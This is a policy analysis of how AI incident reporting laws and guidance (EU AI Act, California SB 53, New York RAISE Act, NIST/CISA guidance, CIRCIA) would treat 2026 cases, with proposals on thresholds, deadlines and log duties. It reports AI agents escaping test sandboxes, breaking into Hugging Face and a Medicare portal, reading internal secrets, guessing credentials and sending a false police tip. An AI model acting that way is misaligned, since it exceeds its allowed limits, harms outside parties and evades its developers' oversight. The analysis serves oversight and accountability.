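Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

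The list is based on harm, but its thresholds are far lower than those for a catastrophic risk in SB 53. One person becoming seriously ill is enough to trigger a report, and in principle a breach of rights is also enough, even if it injures nobody.

Legal writers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably would not cover it, because the attack caused none of the four results. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

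There are at least three ways to argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. The first relies on the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches, although a court could decide that the Commission had added a fifth item to a list of four. The second relies on the list's item on fundamental rights. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so if the agents reached personal data that EU law protects, that might be an infringement. The answer would then depend on what was in the files. The third relies on the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the signatories committed to reporting cyber incidents. But this argument would not cover Meta, which disclosed a similar incident but did not sign the Code.

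Another dispute concerns unreleased models. The Commission told Soares that providers' obligations apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to her that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. If the duty to report doesn't cover such models, most of the 2026 break-ins might not have to be reported, because they happened during tests.

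The Commission appears to take the broad view. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to submit a report, which she describes as required under the Act, after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A company that wants to avoid trouble with the AI Office should therefore assume that escapes from testing are reportable. It is unclear whether a court would agree, and the first company to face a large fine will have good reason to challenge this interpretation. The trigger has not given the Commission a full picture of incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report in November that the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

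### The federal definition

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains the clearest definition based on an agent's conduct. It covers "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits, whether during development, testing or ordinary use. People will disagree about what several of these words mean.

"Significant" has no definition. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions like this one as an example of what a control incident could involve. Buying eggs is presumably not significant, while buying a tanker of fuel presumably is, so somebody will have to set a threshold.

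The phrase "explicit or implicit" means that the operator need not have thought of the rule in advance. This is sensible, because nobody writes down every website where an agent should not submit a form. If only explicit limits counted, a company could reduce its reportable incidents by giving its agents vaguer instructions. Including implicit limits mostly prevents this, but people will argue afterwards about what was implied. Soares reports that in Google's case, Gemini guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. The definition depends on what the operator directed, so the model's mistaken belief should not matter. But if the testers' instructions were ambiguous enough, Google could say that the testers had more or less told the model to guess the credentials.

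"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker directed, whether through prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. This distinction is useful for research, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions needs a different repair from one that ignores its operator. It works less well as a condition for reporting, because when an agent has read 1,000 web pages before doing something strange, its developer may need weeks to establish whether one of them contained a hidden instruction. A mandatory version of the definition would need a rule that companies report such events while the cause is unknown and reclassify them later. The rule might also have to cover agents that influence one another, as OpenAI's did on their message board. Under the current wording, the whole group would probably count as acting without instructions, because neither OpenAI nor an attacker had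 written the messages.

The Super Intelligence Force did not define the incidents that it told companies to disclose, although the federal government calls this disclosure mandatory. Hoefer understands the task force to be looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks to get a model to ignore its rules). Many of those are attacker-directed. The federal government's other trigger is carefully defined, but reporting under it is voluntary.

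### Five cases under four triggers

The table applies the triggers to four real cases and one hypothetical case. In the hypothetical case, shown in the last row, OpenAI's agents read the 956 secrets stored on the company's internal systems, as they did in reality, but stop without touching anyone else's systems. The first column of answers also applies to New York and Illinois, to the extent that their definitions match California's.

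| Case | SB 53 | EU serious incident | Federal control incident | OpenAI's proposed trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Visa forms | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Police tip | No | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Secrets on OpenAI's own systems | Probably not | Unclear | Yes | No |

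The Hugging Face incident is clearly a control incident, since no one had told the agents to leave the test and run code on another company's servers. It also fits OpenAI's proposed wording, because the agents bypassed security controls and took private code.

SB 53 does not cover the Medicare breach, because the breach injured nobody and came nowhere near a catastrophe, and no account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. It is unclear whether the EU rules cover it, because none of the four listed harms seems to have occurred. The Australian government believed that the agent had not accessed personal information, and the rights item concerns obligations under EU law, which hardly apply to an Australian statistics portal. That leaves the non-binding guidance on cybersecurity breaches. The federal definition covers the breach, because OpenAI had asked for figures on medicines and had not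 asked the agent to get into non-public parts of the portal. OpenAI's own proposal would probably cover it too. The company might reply that aggregate statistics and file names are not confidential, but the files were non-public.

The visa form incident is a good test because so little went wrong. It did no damage to people or systems, so it would not trigger a report under SB 53 or OpenAI's proposal, and almost certainly not under the EU's list. It still counts as a control incident because the model left its practice environment. It is arguable whether 20 incomplete applications are "significant", but the White House's reaction suggests that officials would think so.

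The police tip probably meets the federal definition, because the agencies' examples include starting unauthorised communications with outsiders. The only doubt is over exactly what Anthropic had asked the model to do. The tip doesn't meet the other triggers because it caused no injury or listed harm and there was no security control to bypass. A single injury could have made it reportable under SB 53's item on loss of control. In the EU, the injury would have had to be serious.

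The laws and proposals differ most on the imagined case. OpenAI's proposal does not apply because no outsider is harmed. SB 53 would apply only if reading the secrets involved deceiving the company and also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the EU, one could argue either that nothing on the list had happened or that an agent searching through its developer's credentials is just the kind of cybersecurity breach the Commission meant. Under the federal definition, it is an incident. A report would also be most useful for preventing harm in this case, because the agents have got past the company's controls but have not yet attacked anyone.

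Only the federal definition covers all five cases, which is a strong argument for basing a legal duty on it. But it would need to be narrowed, or companies would have to report trivial incidents such as the one involving eggs. A reasonable version would require a report when an agent's uninstructed actions significantly affect an outsider, or when the agent defeats a security control or its own monitoring, even inside the company. All five cases would meet that test, assuming that the visa forms and the tip count as significant. Companies would not have to report an agent that edits the wrong file in its own sandbox.

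### Near-misses

The federal agencies value near-misses, events that almost became control incidents, because they may reveal gaps in controls before an incident occurs. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, goes further and recommends expanding mandatory reporting to near-misses, as well as to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI's reason is that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, company disclosures, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

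The obvious objection is that agencies would be overwhelmed by reports. Agents try things constantly, and most of what they try fails. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 the agent tries to open a website that the firewall blocks. That company alone would produce 100 possible near-misses a day, or 36,500 a year. These numbers are invented, but the real ones could easily be larger. An agency with a dozen analysts would not read every report, and an important one might go unread for months.

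The strength of this objection depends on how a near-miss is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* uses a working definition of an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most of the 2026 control incidents that did no serious damage, including the visa forms, would be near-misses in that sense. Adding them to SB 53 or the EU's list might produce dozens of extra reports a year, which is manageable. In the federal sense, a near-miss is an event that nearly became a control incident, such as the blocked websites. GovAI wants to expand the state and EU regimes, which start from harm, so the objection to its proposal is weaker than it first appears.

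Even the federal category could be smaller. When a firewall blocks an agent's first attempt to reach a forbidden website, the control has worked, so calling the event a near-miss is a stretch. The case is stronger if the agent gets past the firewall and fails only because a password has expired. A rule could define a near-miss as an event in which the agent got past at least one safeguard or was stopped only by luck. Companies would still have to record blocked attempts, because a sudden rise would be worth knowing about, but they could report them as a total.

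A common compromise is to make reports of serious events mandatory and reports of near-misses voluntary. One proposal described by Bloomberg Government would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while reporting near-misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Before the 2026 cases, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, called for a hybrid system with a mandatory part. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* looks at nine safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

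In aviation, the usual comparison, US pilots and other workers send roughly 100,000 voluntary safety reports a year to a system that NASA runs, so a reporting system can handle a large volume if it has staff to screen the reports. But pilots have reasons to report that AI developers lack. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, NASA removes their names, and a report can protect them from some penalties. Removing the name from a report about a frontier model would do little to hide its source, because only a handful of companies could have written it.

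The German wiki is not an encouraging precedent for voluntary reports either. Under the Bloomberg Government proposal, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the wiki, Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, because none of them involved a death, disrupted infrastructure or dangerous materials. Since reporting would be voluntary for nearly every known escape, the proposal would leave things roughly as they are.

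Mandatory reports in batches look better. Each large developer would send the agency a quarterly summary with the number of near-misses of each type, the number of agent runs they came from and a few paragraphs on the worst ones. If the six companies that signed the White House accord all did this, the agency would receive 24 documents a year. The number of runs is important because 50 near-misses in 1,000 runs is a far higher rate than 50 in a billion. Including it would also stop the companies that look hardest for near-misses from appearing to be the worst behaved. Existing law has a place for such summaries, since SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

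Requiring companies to report near-misses in batches also makes it less tempting to play down an event. If reporting near-misses were voluntary, a company could avoid reporting a borderline event by calling it a near-miss. With compulsory batches, that label would only delay the report by a few weeks, and the agency could question the label afterwards.

Waiting for a quarterly summary can still do harm. OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board in late May, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. A summary of the second quarter, covering events up to 30 June, might well have reached the agency after the attack had started. The case for reporting the message board immediately is that the agents had already got on to the internet, which made the event a control incident rather than a near-miss. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI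 Risks* (2026), the slides from a workshop in May, separates formal notifications to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge between developers, researchers and governments. Quarterly summaries belong mostly to that exchange. Some true near-misses would also need a faster route. For instance, if an agent nearly escapes through a flaw in software that other developers also use, the people who can fix the flaw should be told promptly, because other companies' agents could escape through it too.

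### Severity scales

Under the federal definition, an agent that reads some of its developer's passwords and 700 agents that attack another company are both control incidents. A severity scale would let an agency treat them differently without arguing about whether each one counts. The company would rate the event on a fixed list of factors, and the rating would determine how soon it had to report, how much detail it had to give and whether anyone investigated. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near-misses needs a scale like this, because otherwise each company would decide which ones were serious enough.

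The nuclear industry has used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale since 1990. It has seven levels, each representing an event about ten times as severe as the one below. Ratings reflect harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and the failure of safety systems meant to back one another up. An event that releases no radiation can therefore get a serious rating if only one safeguard was left. An AI scale should do the same. Otherwise the incident involving secrets on OpenAI's own systems would rate close to zero, since it did no damage outside the company.

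There is no common federal scale for control incidents yet. The October guidance names two factors that affect severity, the agent's actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. It lists "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work. Until the agencies write the scale, they advise organisations to set up their own severity scoring. This is better than nothing, and it will give the agencies drafts to compare, but companies may give the same incident different scores.

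Whoever writes the scale must decide whether to combine the factors into one number. The police tip was a small departure from the model's task that could have seriously harmed whoever it accused. The imagined case involves a severe loss of control but no effect on outsiders. A single score might put both at the same level, and readers would learn nothing about either. Separate scores for how far the agent got beyond its limits and for the damage would be more useful and hardly more work.

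Early scores will often be wrong, as the first counts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were. Companies also have an incentive to score their incidents low at first. The rules should therefore require a company to update its score when the facts change, and should let the agency overrule it. The agencies could also score how long the event went unnoticed, which their guidance does not list as a factor. The Medicare breach, in which an agent looked up the price of medicines, would score fairly low on damage, but OpenAI took 54 days to discover it, and an agent could have done much more in that time.

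## How quickly a report should be made

OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had got into the Medicare portal. None of the fixed reporting deadlines that US states and the European Union have set for AI would have started during that time, because they all start when the developer learns of an incident.

A deadline could start when the agent acts, when the developer notices, or when the company decides the event is reportable. The company then has to tell the victim and the government, perhaps on different days. Hoefer finds at least three separate clocks in the case of the false police tip. The victim may also find out before or after the developer does. Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, but Services Australia, which was both the victim and part of the government, knew nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.

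### The deadlines and their starting points

The last column of the table shows what OpenAI's deadline for reporting the Medicare breach would have been under each rule, if the rule had applied and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 11 August. Most of the rules would not have applied.

| Rule | Time allowed | Starting point | Medicare date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident | 26 August |
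| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did | 14 August |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Developer learns of the incident | 14 August |
| All three state laws, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the risk | 12 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | No fixed date |
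| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 13 August |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | 16 August |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | As above | 21 August |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above | 26 August |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | "Immediately" | Not specified | 11 August, if counted from discovery |

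The Code of Practice gives a company five days to report a hack, less time than it gives for a death. The shorter deadline makes sense because a hack may still be spreading, and it can take a while to establish that a model contributed to a death. The five-day rule also supports the argument that companies that signed the Code, including OpenAI, have to report hacks.

The starting points differ more than they seem to. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a developer could argue that it has discovered an incident only when it concludes that the event meets the legal definition. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had found the Medicare breach on 11 August and its lawyers had decided on 5 September that it was reportable. On that reading, the deadline would have been 20 September, ten days after OpenAI actually wrote to Services Australia.

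New York's law mostly closes this gap. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours run either from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The Act does not specify which applies if the dates differ, but the second option would have little purpose unless the earlier date counted. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, Illinois's 72 hours run from "learning of" the incident, which is closer to California's wording.

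None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting period. An OpenAI team knew about the agents' message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with July's outage did not. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's, and if the law had covered the event, even California's 15 days would have run out by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If only the leaders' knowledge counted, the period would not have started before the attack. A law could start the period when any employee responsible for running, monitoring or securing the agents reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

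"Immediately" may be the easiest deadline in the table to miss without consequences, even though it sounds the strictest. Nobody can say whether a company that takes four days to check its logs has disclosed immediately. A 72-hour limit may allow more time, but an agency can prove that a company broke it.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine a short deadline with a broader trigger. It lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it causes no injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, predicts that this would require a federal report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its sandbox. The deadline would then apply to most of the 2026 escapes, but reporting would still depend on the developer noticing them.

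### The Medicare delay

Stone and others put the delay in the Medicare case at 84 days. The break-in took 54 days to discover, and notice came 30 days after that. By their count, 64% of the delay came before any deadline that runs from discovery could have started.

The total is a day too long because it mixes time zones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. In Australian time, the agent broke in early on 19 June, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September. That is 54 days before discovery and 29 after, or 83 in total, which raises the share before discovery to 65%.

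If OpenAI had used all 15 days that California allows, Services Australia would have heard 69 days after the break-in. It would have heard after 57 days under New York's 72-hour deadline, and after 54 if OpenAI had reported on the day of discovery. Replacing California's deadline with New York's would therefore have saved 12 days. No deadline that runs from discovery could have saved more than 29 days.

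Reporting the vulnerability 29 days earlier would still have been worthwhile. OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" in the portal, and the agency's staff confirmed on 15 September that it existed. For about a month, OpenAI knew of a vulnerability in a government server that the government did not know about, and somebody with worse intentions could have found it.

The other Australian agencies waited as long or longer to be told. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. According to Information Age, the agent had tried the institute's data before Medicare's, so the institute was targeted first but told last, 97 days later. A rule should make clear that reporting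 on one victim does not suspend the deadline for reporting on the others.

The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for public tip-offs for almost 36 hours, half the time that New York will allow for a report. News of the breach took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. A law that tracks only when the company sends its report would not capture these delays.

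### The police tip

Most of the delay in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police also came before detection, though the public dates are less exact. Even if the model sent the tip on 31 July, Anthropic noticed on 21 September and the police heard about the incident on 10 October, 52 of the 71 days (73%) passed before detection. If the model sent the tip earlier in July, the share would be higher.

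Anthropic may well have met a 15-day deadline here, and a 72-hour one would have saved about two weeks at most. Neither deadline would have helped the police much. A false tip does harm when officers act on it, which could be the same afternoon. To help, Anthropic would have had to notice the tip within hours, which would have required checking the model's messages as they went out.

### Duties to detect incidents and keep logs

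A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage developers from searching their old logs, because they don't have to report what they never find. Shorter deadlines and larger fines make this temptation stronger. OpenAI did search. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and found the Medicare breach 22 days later, in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A more cynical company's lawyers might have advised against that review.

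Counting the deadline from when the agent acts would remove that excuse. A California State Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 this way, with reports due "within 15 days of the incident", although the enacted law counts from discovery. Under the committee's version, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 3 July, 39 days before it knew about it. Such a deadline would give developers a strong reason to monitor their agents, but a company that found an old incident would already have broken the law. Reporting the incident would bring a penalty that the company might avoid by keeping quiet. Companies have found many of the known incidents by searching old records, so this drawback seems to outweigh the benefit.

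It would be better to keep the deadline running from discovery and add separate duties to detect incidents. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to search its agents' internet activity every week for contact with systems outside the task. If the search had caught the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have known by 25 June. Even under California's 15-day deadline, it would have had to report the breach by 10 July, 22 days after the break-in. That is more than a month earlier than an instant deadline would have produced a report without the search. OpenAI would also have had 15 days' warning before its agents began attacking Hugging Face.

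Incidents like these can be hard to detect. The Medicare agent sent its instructions through the portal's public reporting interface, so its traffic may have looked much like an ordinary query. A search for hacking would probably have missed the police tip. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI systems' capabilities have outpaced the ability to detect loss of control. Legislators also have no finished standard to copy. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the agency's report on its May workshop, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

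The federal guidance is a start. In it, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to route an agent's network access through a monitored gateway, watch for unexpected activity, test and secure the monitors themselves, and retain evidence. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a sensible precaution because an agent that has got past its limits might be able to edit the record of what it did. All of the guidance is voluntary, though OpenAI's proposal to California would make some monitoring compulsory.

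A binding version could be fairly short. Developers and outside evaluators would log every command and network request from agents that can reach the internet, search those logs on a fixed schedule, and keep them for at least a year. Ninety days would be too short, since some of the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October dated from May. When a company confirmed a new kind of incident, it would also have a deadline for searching its older logs for similar behaviour, which OpenAI did voluntarily after the Hugging Face incident. This would be a lot of work, since OpenAI still has petabytes of logs to review, but automated tools can do the first pass. The duty could apply first to training and testing, where most of the known break-ins happened and where logs are less likely to contain customers' private conversations.

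Governments could build on two existing state laws. The RAISE Act requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and New York's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't follow their own framework. A developer that promised weekly log searches and then skipped them could face penalties, but it doesn't have to promise them. Illinois also requires an independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the law's most notable addition. An auditor could stage a harmless escape without warning and time how long the company takes to notice.

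Reports should also say when the company discovered the incident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reporting forms to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't require the discovery date, even though California's deadline depends on it. The agencies could probably add it to the forms themselves. With both dates, they could check whether a report was on time and compare how quickly companies notice their agents' behaviour.

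### Early reports and accurate ones

Companies have some good reasons to wait. In the first hours, the engineers who could write the report may be the same people who are trying to stop the agents. Early accounts are also often wrong, as they were at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had alerted the government early in the Medicare case, it would have had to say that an AI agent had been inside a Medicare system and that the company did not yet know whether the agent had reached patients' records. This would have caused considerable alarm, even though no personal information is believed to have been involved.

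The first of these reasons hardly applies to an incident that a company finds in old logs. The Medicare agent had finished its work weeks earlier, so reporting it would not have distracted anyone from stopping it. A company searching billions of runs may find many possible incidents at once, which is a reason to let it report them briefly, and perhaps together, rather than to give it more time.

Waiting did not produce a settled account either. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, Stanciuc reported that the agent had taken login credentials. OpenAI also said in the email that the model had created a small test file on the server, which answers a question still in public dispute two weeks later. So the agency had useful information from the company long before the public dispute ended,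 and it could have had some of it in August.

Fischer and Presta reported that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The admission is convincing because little of the email depended on a finished investigation. Services Australia needed to know which interface was vulnerable and how. The assurance about patients' records would have taken longer, and OpenAI could have sent it later.

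The argument for waiting is even weaker for the police tip. Anthropic only needed to write, "The tip you received from us on this date came from an AI model and is false," and could have done so within minutes of being sure.

### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting lets a government have both a fast report and an accurate one. Under the EU Code, signatories must follow their first report with an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California and New York have only a weak version of this. A developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report", but that rule does not require it to correct a first report that turns out to be badly wrong.

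**First alert.** A sensible deadline would be 24 hours after the company forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, if the agent may still be active or someone outside the company can still limit the damage, and 72 hours otherwise. The Medicare breach would have fallen under the 24-hour limit because the vulnerability was still open, so the alert would have been due on 12 August. The company should list the systems involved, the dates, a person to call, whether the agent has stopped and what the recipient should do now. It should mark each statement as confirmed, suspected or unknown. It should not have to explain why the event meets the legal definition, as the California and New York forms require, because it would then send the draft to its lawyers first.

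Fifteen days is too long to wait for a first warning, but it is a good deadline for an updated report. In the Medicare case, the update would have been due on 26 August. By then OpenAI could have corrected its first alert, listed the other Australian sites it knew about, described what the agent read or changed, and confirmed that it had preserved the logs. Further updates could follow every four weeks, as in the Code, or sooner if the company finds another victim or learns that it has understated the harm.

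The **final report** should help others learn from the incident. It should give a full account of what the agent did and why the safeguards failed, describe the repairs, and state what the company found when it searched for similar events. Sixty days seems enough for most cases, with extensions for the largest. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident 37 days after linking the incident to its own agents.

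The Code's 60-day deadline for a final report should start at a different point when an incident is discovered long after it ended. If an incident is "resolved" once the agent stops, the Medicare breach was resolved on 18 June and the final report would have been due on 17 August, six days after OpenAI discovered the breach. If the 60 days were counted from the first alert instead, an alert on 12 August would have made the final report due on 11 October.

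## Whether cyber incident reporting rules fit

Most of the escapes that made headlines in 2026 were break-ins, and governments have spent years building rules for reporting break-ins. Legislators should check whether those rules are enough before writing new ones. In Congress, Democrats want new security guardrails for AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws, Johnson (2026) reported on 2 December in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. For incident reporting, the Republican complaint is premature because the main federal law has not taken effect.

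### How CIRCIA works

Congress passed that law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces it to the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In the first, hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. In the second, ransomware led a company to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Until then, the government had mostly relied on companies to volunteer information.

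CIRCIA leaves many details to a rule that CISA must write. Under the proposed rule, a company that found an intruder in its systems would work through four questions.

**Is it a covered entity?** The rule applies to 16 sectors, and LexBlog lists information technology, energy, water and healthcare among them. An organisation in one of these sectors is covered if it exceeds the federal size standards for a small business. Certain kinds of organisation, such as hospitals and some defence contractors, are covered at any size. In *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), a security executive says that about 316,000 entities would have to comply.

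According to Morrison Foerster's *CISA's Very Broad Proposed Rule*, an incident counts as substantial if it disrupts business, causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, seriously affects the safety of operations, or involves a break-in through a supplier. Near-misses do not count, because the definition in the U.S. Code excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardises a system.

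**When did the company reasonably believe that the incident had occurred?** It has 72 hours from that point to report to CISA.

**Did it pay a ransom?** It must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to report.

The company would then have to keep its logs and other evidence for two years. If it fails to report, CISA can ask it for the information and then subpoena it, and the Justice Department can take the matter to court. In return, the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and limits their use against the company.

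CISA published the proposed rule in April 2024, then missed the statutory deadline for a final rule in October 2025 and later targets in May and September 2026. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found it still pending on 10 November. Such reviews normally last up to 90 days, in this case until 30 December, and a rule this costly cannot usually take effect until 60 days after publication. The earliest companies could have to comply is therefore about February 2027. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. The final rule could also be narrower than the proposal, as many comments requested.

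### The EU, Australia and the UK

Other governments are further along. The EU's main cyber law, NIS2, is a directive, so each member state has to write it into its own law.

| Rule | Who reports | Time allowed | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: CIRCIA | Organisations in 16 sectors | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule under White House review in November 2026 |
| EU: NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that | National laws due by October 2024, and many countries were late |
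| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Those responsible for critical assets | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 hours | Reporting compulsory since 2022 |
| UK: 2018 network security regulations | Essential services and some digital providers | 72 hours | In force since 2018 |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | The same groups, plus data centres and IT service companies | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 hours | Went to Parliament in November 2025 |

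Australia has also required businesses with turnover above A$3 million to report ransom payments within 72 hours since May 2025.

NIS2 and the British bill already use staged reports, which would suit escapes, and a first notice within 24 hours is quick enough to be useful. NIS2 also lets organisations report near-misses voluntarily, even if the directive doesn't otherwise cover them. A hospital in Lyon that found a strange agent in its network would have a faster and more flexible way to report it than a hospital in Ohio.

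Australia's 12-hour deadline is the shortest in the table, but it did not apply to the Medicare portal because the Act excludes most assets that the federal government owns. Even if the Act had covered the portal, the 12 hours would have started only when Services Australia became aware of the break-in, which took 83 days.

### Victims report, but developers hold the logs

All these rules put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems the incident affects. Under the U.S. Code, a covered entity that "experiences" a cyber incident must report it. This makes sense for ordinary attacks, because the other party is a criminal who won't report them. In a control incident, the other party is usually a company that could report it, since it has a legal department and a full record of what its agent did.

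If CIRCIA had been in force in July, it might well have covered Hugging Face, since Cooley's *CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations* suggests that the draft could reach companies that have never thought of themselves as critical infrastructure. Hugging Face could then have told CISA what the agents had reached, but not whose they were or who else they were attacking. OpenAI could have found both answers in its records, but CIRCIA would not have required it to report an attack on someone else.

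OpenAI could have listed the intrusions on Modal and the four other services in a single report. Under a victim-based rule, CISA would have heard about each intrusion only if the victim had noticed it, had been a covered entity and had judged the incident substantial.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal Key Practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Relying on CIRCIA would do little about this, because it would impose a legal deadline on an organisation that is still trying to work out what happened to it and require nothing of the company that knows.

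CIRCIA might still apply to the developers. A large AI company plausibly belongs to the information technology sector, so it would have to report substantial incidents on its own systems. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems, which looks like a substantial loss of confidentiality. But the federal definition covers only events that happen "without lawful authority", and OpenAI could argue that software it was running on its own machines had that authority. It is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed. If CISA thinks such events count, it could say so with little extra work in guidance published alongside the final rule. The government would then have grounds to require reports of some escapes before the agents got outside the company.

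### Source and target

A deeper problem is that cybersecurity incidents and control incidents are defined differently. The usual federal definition of a cybersecurity incident is based on what is put at risk. It covers an occurrence that jeopardises "the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of information or an information system". In the Key Practices, NIST, NSA and CISA quote this definition to contrast it with a control incident, which they define by its source, and conclude that the two categories overlap only partly. An agent that breaks into a company's server causes both kinds of incident. A ransomware gang causes only a cybersecurity incident, while an agent that moves a robot arm without being told to, one of the agencies' own examples, may cause only a control incident.

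The two kinds of report lead to different repairs. A report about the Medicare portal as a target would describe the server's vulnerability, and Services Australia would fix it. That is worth doing, but the agent had already tried another Australian institute's data before Medicare, and it might have moved on to a third site if the portal had been closed to it. A report about the agent as a source would prompt an investigation into why it kept going when it couldn't get the figures by permitted means, and fixing that would protect every site the agent might visit.

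The two definitions also produce different counts. OpenAI's runaway test in July was arguably one control incident but at least six cybersecurity incidents: one at Hugging Face, four on the other services and one on Modal. A government that kept only cyber records might see six separate, modest intrusions. When CISA announced changes to its reporting form in November, it said that better data would help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. But analysts usually make such connections from shared addresses, tools and habits, and agents that improvise may leave fewer of those than a criminal gang does. The developer could easily report that the intrusions all came from the same test.

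CISA's early work on AI also started from the system under attack. In June 2024 it held an exercise for more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft site in Virginia. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise dealt with incidents that jeopardise the AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information on them. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* says the agency used this exercise and a second one to prepare a playbook for AI security incidents. The playbook should help a company whose chatbot somebody has hacked, but it is less useful when a chatbot hacks other systems.

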